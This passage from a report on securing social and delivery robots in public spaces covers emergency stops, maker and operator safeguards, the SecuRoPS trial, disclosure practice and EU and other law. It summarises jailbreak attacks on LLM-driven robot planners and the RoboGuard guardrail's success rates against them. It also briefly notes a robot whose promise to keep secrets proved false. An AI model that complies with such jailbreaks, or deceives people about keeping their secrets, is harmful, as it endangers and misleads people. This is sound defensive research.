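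All 40 delivery robots in the Irvine survey had an emergency button. If the button cuts the power directly, a remote attacker can't override it, but someone still has to reach it. A robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 3 metres in the three seconds a waiter might need to get there. The button is therefore more useful for ending a continuing attack than for preventing the first collision.

The Yarbo demonstration showed the problem with relying on the button on the machine. Verge editor Sean Hollister lay down in front of the 200-pound (91-kilogram) mower, and it began to climb onto his chest. Andreas Makris was controlling it from nearly 6,000 miles away and could not have pressed the button. A person trapped under a robot may not be able to reach it either.

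Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but a humanoid's legs may go limp, and it could fall on the person who pressed the emergency stop button. To lower itself gently, the robot would need power and working software, which the attacker may control. One solution would be a small independent controller that can only make the robot crouch. Until humanoids have something like it, keeping the public the robot's height away is safer than relying on the button.

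### Is the danger overstated?

The record supports a fairly relaxed view of these attacks. The known injuries to people near robots in public places came from accidents, malfunctions, or people misusing a robot they already controlled. People don't need to hack a robot to hurt a stranger, or to stop the robot, which they can kick over. People who find flaws can also earn good money legally. The Rundown Robotics' *DJI pays $30K for mass robot vacuum hack* reports that DJI rewarded a hobbyist who gained access to thousands of its vacuums.

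Most demonstrations also took place under favourable conditions, with skilled researchers attacking a robot they had bought. Even the well-documented Unitree flaws have not yet been independently reproduced at scale across all software versions, according to *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, a guide from the Czech research institute CIIRC CTU.

Some warnings go beyond the evidence. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) states in a caption that researchers found the G1 quietly transmitting audio and video, but those researchers could not confirm that such data left the robot. The company, which sells information about security threats, also considers a major incident involving robots or similar machines "almost certain" within a decade. Its examples include a factory shutdown and industrial espionage, so the prediction could come true without any attack on a robot in a public place.

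However, conditions are changing faster than the record can show. Attacking robots used to require specialist knowledge, which helped protect them, and AI is clearly reducing that need. IOActive (2026) argues that AI has removed it, but that is probably too strong, since the study behind the claim used professional operators. Recorded Future describes demonstrations at the GEEKCon conference in Shanghai in which hijacked robots passed the attack to others nearby, even ones nobody was using.

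Ordinary safety tests may not catch these dangers. VicOne told The Robot Report that an attack can create conditions outside a maker's usual test plan. For example, a robot might pass every test for avoiding children, but those tests would have been run with its collision detection switched on.

The strongest reason to think people underestimate the danger is that a large attack can be both rare and very harmful. Suppose, for illustration, that a maker has 5,000 robots. Each year attackers hijack one of them individually, and there is a one-in-500 chance that someone takes over the whole fleet through the cloud. Fleet attacks would then affect ten robots a year on average (5,000 / 500), ten times as many as individual attacks. Yet there would be a 98% chance of no fleet attack in ten years (0.998¹⁰ ≈ 0.98), so a decade without one would be only weak evidence that fleets are safe.

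A restaurant with one serving robot can therefore reasonably worry more about spills than about hackers, but the robot's maker shouldn't, because it is responsible for the whole fleet.

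## What would stop these attacks, and who has to act?

Robot makers have to make most of the changes, because only they can change how a robot and its cloud service check who is allowed to give commands. Operators, such as hotels and hospitals, can keep strangers off the robot's network and stop the robot quickly when something goes wrong. Visitors can do little except check with staff and report odd behaviour. Laws in several places already require some of these measures, but the broadest European duties do not start until 2027.

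### What makers can build in

| Measure | Attack path it closes | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different secret for each robot | One purchased robot unlocking all the others | An extra production step and a protected database | A cloud that gives the secret to the wrong person |
| Ownership check on every command | One customer controlling another's robot | Testing every function with two accounts | Stolen or forgotten staff accounts |
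| Signed updates | Strangers installing altered software | Guarding the signing key for years | A stolen key or a hostile maker |
| Speech separated from motor control | A sentence that turns into a dangerous movement | A less flexible robot | Lies, insults and fraud |
| Speed and force limits on a separate controller | Violent movement after a takeover | Extra hardware and safety testing | Spying, and spills of hot food |

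A maker with a limited budget should start with the ownership check. It blocks an attack that can reach every robot at once, and the maker can add it in the cloud without modifying the robots. A separate safety controller costs more and is hard to add to robots already in use, so the maker should plan for it before production starts.

The maker can separate speech from motor control by letting the conversation program request only actions from a short list, such as "go to the lifts". A second program, preferably on its own computer, decides whether to allow each action and then drives the motors. An attacker with root access to the conversation program's computer could still send the robot to the lifts, but couldn't make it ram someone on the way. The drawback is that the robot can't take a guest to a destination that isn't on the list, even if its language model understands the request.

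### Checking a plan before the robot moves

A short list doesn't suit a robot that has to make its own plans in changing surroundings. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks such plans in three steps.

1. The designer writes general rules, such as not harming anyone, and describes what the robot can do.
2. A second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map of places, objects and people. It produces precise conditions, for example that the robot must not enter the area where a person is standing. This model never receives the user's words, so a visitor can't talk it into anything.
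3. A conventional program checks the plan against all the conditions, φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ, where ∧ means "and". If the plan violates any of them, the program replaces it with one that complies.

The team proved mathematically that the third step always enforces the conditions, but the second step might produce the wrong ones. For instance, it might not classify a hammer as a possible weapon.

The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven harmful tasks, including blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and colliding with a person. They worded each task in ten ways and tried each wording in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 trials per attack.

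| Attack on the robot's planner | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Request inside a standard jailbreak text | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Automated jailbreak | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Automated jailbreak by an attacker who can see RoboGuard's internal data | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The researchers also made 35 harmful requests to a real Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled research vehicle, not a social robot. RoboGuard blocked every attempt by the automated jailbreak, which always worked without it. Still, no failures in 35 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8% (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05). RoboGuard also allowed all ten harmless tasks, but ten are too few to reveal a low rate of false alarms.

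RoboGuard relies on an accurate map, so an attacker who hides a person from the robot's sensors also hides that person from RoboGuard. It checks planned actions but not speech, so it wouldn't stop a robot from asking for bank details.

Other safeguards did less well in 2026 tests. The plan checker PROTEA raised many false alarms with some models, and Dorzhiev's message filter missed about a tenth of disguised attacks. A plan checker is therefore worth adding to fixed limits on speed and permissions, but it shouldn't replace them.

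### What operators can do

An operator can't repair the robot's software, but can make it harder to reach.

| Measure | Attack path it closes | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for the robot | Guests' laptops and infected office computers | A few hours of setup, perhaps new equipment | The maker's cloud, Bluetooth and touch |
| Unused radios switched off | Takeover by someone nearby | Staff must switch them on again for maintenance | Wi-Fi and cloud attacks |
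| Covered and locked ports | Plugging in a cable or USB stick | A cheap cover, slower repairs | All wireless attacks |
| A personal account for each employee | Shared passwords and former staff | Closing accounts promptly | Current staff who misuse their access |
| Logs stored outside the robot | None, but they show who sent a command | Storage, and new privacy risks | The attack itself |
| Training to recognise and stop a misbehaving robot | None, but it shortens an attack | An hour or so per employee each year | The first few seconds |

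For a restaurant with one robot, the separate network and the training are probably the best value. A hospital with 20 robots also needs the logs, because without them it may not be able to tell whether a missing delivery was due to a fault, a mistake or a theft. The logs record who went where, so the hospital should delete them after a set period unless it needs them for an investigation.

Andreas Makris told IEEE Spectrum that no system will ever be completely secure. An operator therefore needs a plan for a robot that staff have to stop. In a hospital, it could look like this:

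1. The nearest employee presses the stop button and moves people away.
2. The IT department blocks the robot from the network, so that an attacker can't take over again when someone restarts it.
3. A nurse opens the compartment with a physical key and delivers the medicine by hand.
4. Staff write down the time and what the robot did. They don't reset it until someone has copied the logs.
5. The hospital asks the maker whether other robots have the same problem, and keeps this one out of service until it gets an answer.

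Staff should practise this at least once with the real machine. A loaded delivery robot is hard to push, and people need to know how to release its brakes if it stops in front of a fire exit.

### How visitors can check a robot

Visitors need a way to check a robot without relying on the robot itself, because an impostor can carry its own sign or QR code. A hospital could put a fixed notice at the entrance with a picture of each robot, its number, the questions it may ask and a telephone number for reports. The notice costs little and makes impostors easier to spot, but it doesn't help against a hijacked robot that looks genuine and asks only its usual questions.

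### SecuRoPS and its trial at a university

Operators and makers can each easily assume that the other will handle a problem. SecuRoPS, a Norwegian research project on the security of social robots in public places, tries to prevent this with a framework that covers a robot's whole working life. *Towards a User-centred Security Framework for Social Robots in Public Spaces* (2023) set out the plan for the framework. Oruma and colleagues proposed it partly because they found that existing safety standards had mostly been written for industrial robots.

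The finished framework has 14 phases, starting with whether the organisation needs a robot and continuing through choosing a model, identifying threats, testing, legal checks, deployment and monitoring to a final review. *SecuRoPS Compendium* (Sánchez-Gordón and Colomo-Palacios, 2025) lists 12 accompanying guides, including one on risk management and one on maintenance. This is a lot for a café with one robot, but a hospital or a robot maker could reasonably work through it.

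*From Framework to Reliable Practice* (Oruma, Colomo-Palacios and Gkioulos, November 2025) describes a trial of the framework on ARI, a social robot set up as a receptionist in a public place at Østfold University College. Nobody attacked the robot during the trial. The team masked its cameras, covered its ports, protected its connection with a firewall and a virtual private network, and kept it in one spot. It presented prepared information in English and Norwegian. Visitors could type in their name and email address, which the robot stored locally and deleted on request.

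Thirty-five people, nearly all of them staff or students, used the robot and filled in a questionnaire. Most had never interacted with a social robot before. Of those who answered each question, 80% were positive about physical safety, 85% about privacy, 85% about cybersecurity and 90% about compliance with privacy law. Accessibility scored lowest, at 61%. Participants pointed out that the screen was too high for wheelchair users and that the robot didn't accept speech.

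These figures measure people's confidence in the robot's security rather than the security itself. The cybersecurity question was whether people could see any weaknesses, but nobody can see a missing ownership check by looking at a robot. For the question about tampering, they were told to assume that wireless access was impossible. The sample is also small. The 85% for cybersecurity is 28 of 33 answers, which is compatible with a true rate of about 69% to 93%. The review record of *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2026), the version of the study published in a journal in January 2026, shows that a reviewer asked for more than percentages. The team added comparisons between groups but described them as only indicative.

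Caution can make a robot less appealing. The robot in the trial couldn't run into anyone because it didn't move, but some participants found it too static. Many also skipped through its presentations, so people probably wouldn't read a long privacy notice on the screen.

Some participants wanted the robot to say aloud that it complied with privacy law. This could reassure people about a genuine robot, but a hijacked robot could make the same claim. Eiliko's promise to keep secrets also proved false.

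### Locking the robot without locking out its owner

A robot that runs only software signed by its maker is protected from strangers, but its owner can't repair it either. This matters most when the maker is slow to fix problems or goes out of business. The restriction also hinders researchers, who often need root access to find flaws or to see what a robot sends to its maker.

Locking a robot's software is easier to justify in a lobby than in a laboratory, because attackers can target any method the owner uses to unlock it. A reasonable compromise is to require both a physical key and the owner's account, erase personal data before unlocking, and show a permanent warning that the robot runs unapproved software. Some Android phones already erase their data and show a warning when the owner unlocks them. The robot's speed and force limits should stay locked even after the owner unlocks the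 rest. This adds some development cost and doesn't stop an insider who has both the key and the account.

Researchers also need legal protection. American copyright law generally forbids breaking digital locks on software, but it exempts good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. The exemption is temporary, and the authorities reconsider it every three years.

### Telling the maker first

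In coordinated disclosure, researchers warn a robot's maker about a flaw before publishing it. Many allow about 90 days for a fix, because waiting indefinitely would leave owners unaware that they should disconnect their robots. If the maker doesn't answer, a national response centre can help the researchers reach it.

Bondu acted on a security report almost immediately, while Pudu missed emails, Energize Lab did not respond and Hypershell refused to accept reports. Unitree handled reports much better in 2026 than in 2025, perhaps because of the bad publicity.

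A maker can avoid most of these problems by publishing an address for security reports, assigning someone to read them and promising not to sue researchers who follow its rules. This takes some staff time, and a small company may struggle if AI tools produce a large number of reports. It also doesn't help with flaws that only criminals know about.

### The law in December 2026

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), a European Union law on the security of connected products, covers hardware and software that people can be expected to connect to a device or network (Budapest Business Journal, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). It therefore applies to most networked social robots. Its reporting duties have already started, and its other requirements apply from December 2027. The table lists the main rules for public robots, including rules outside the EU.

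| Rule | When it applies | Main duty | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU radio equipment rules | Since August 2025 | Protect networks, personal data and payments | Robots put on the market earlier |
| CRA reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | Flaws that only researchers have found |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Protect safety functions from tampering | Machines already on the market |
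| Other CRA duties | From 11 December 2027 | Secure design and updates | Robots already on the market, unless substantially modified |
| UK product security law | Since April 2024 | No shared default passwords, a contact for reports, a stated update period | Models sold only to businesses |
| California's connected device law | Since January 2020 | "Reasonable" security features | Robots sold in other states |
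| China's vulnerability rules | Since September 2021 | Report flaws to the industry ministry within two days | No requirements for the robot's design |

Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance, makers have 24 hours to send a first warning after they learn of an exploited flaw or severe incident, and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix if it concerns a flaw, or within a month if it concerns an incident. Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that the duty also covers products sold before September. Makers are also expected to inform affected users.

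A flaw counts as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) of ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the reporting platform. The hijacking of Ecovacs vacuums in 2024 would probably qualify if it happened today. Most known flaws in social robots would not, because researchers have demonstrated them only on their own robots. ENISA also plans to let anyone report flaws and near misses voluntarily, which would give hotels and visitors another option if a robot's maker doesn't reply.

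China's rules require makers to report flaws to the government even if nobody has exploited them. If a researcher privately tells a Chinese robot maker about a flaw, the government will probably learn of it before there is a fix. This gives the authorities an early warning, but could also give the state's own hackers time to exploit the flaw.

The British law would cover a companion robot sold to families, but not a serving robot sold only to restaurants. The United States has no federal equivalent of the CRA. The US ban on importing new foreign-made humanoids depends on where a robot is made, not on how secure it is.

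### New duties in 2027

Interempresas' *Reglamento de Máquinas y Reglamento de Ciberresiliencia, leídos desde la planta* reports that the EU's Machinery Regulation will require new machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to record every intervention in it, including authorised ones. This record would help an investigator find out whether someone had changed a robot's speed limit before a collision.

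In January 2026, industry groups asked to postpone the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity provisions until the CRA fully applies. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) argues that the requirements are unclear, that standards would arrive only in late 2026 and that small makers might have to prove compliance twice. The complaints are fair, but a delay would also postpone protection against attacks that could injure people. The EU had not agreed to a delay by late July, judging by the amendments listed in IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

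The EU will add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. According to the Northern Irish Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), these requirements will apply only if a failure of the AI could endanger people or property and the machine belongs to a category that normally needs outside testing. AI that only provides convenience doesn't count, so a greeting robot's language model may well be exempt. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland. Great Britain is keeping its 2008 machinery rules for now, though the government intends to update them.

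From 11 December 2027, the CRA will require makers to sell products without known exploitable flaws, choose secure default settings and provide free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Stanislavova gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher only for companies with turnover above €600 million, so the maximum for most robot makers would be €15 million.

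The CRA lets most makers assess their own products. Its list of products that need stricter checks includes internet-connected toys that talk or film but doesn't name service robots, so a talking plush toy could face a stricter procedure than a 41-kilogram humanoid. The first supporting standard, published on 18 November 2026, sets general principles, and more than 30 others are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The standards will also cover cloud functions where relevant, which matters because a robot's ownership is usually checked in the cloud.

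The CRA binds makers, importers and distributors, not the hotel or restaurant that uses the robot. Larger hospitals have separate duties under the EU's NIS2 Directive, a law on the security of essential services, which doesn't list hotels or restaurants. The CRA doesn't cover robots that count as medical devices, which have their own rules.

A hotel that buys a robot from a distributor's existing stock in November 2027 could keep it into the 2030s without the CRA ever requiring the maker to update it. The hotel can protect itself by requiring at least five years of security updates in the purchase contract.
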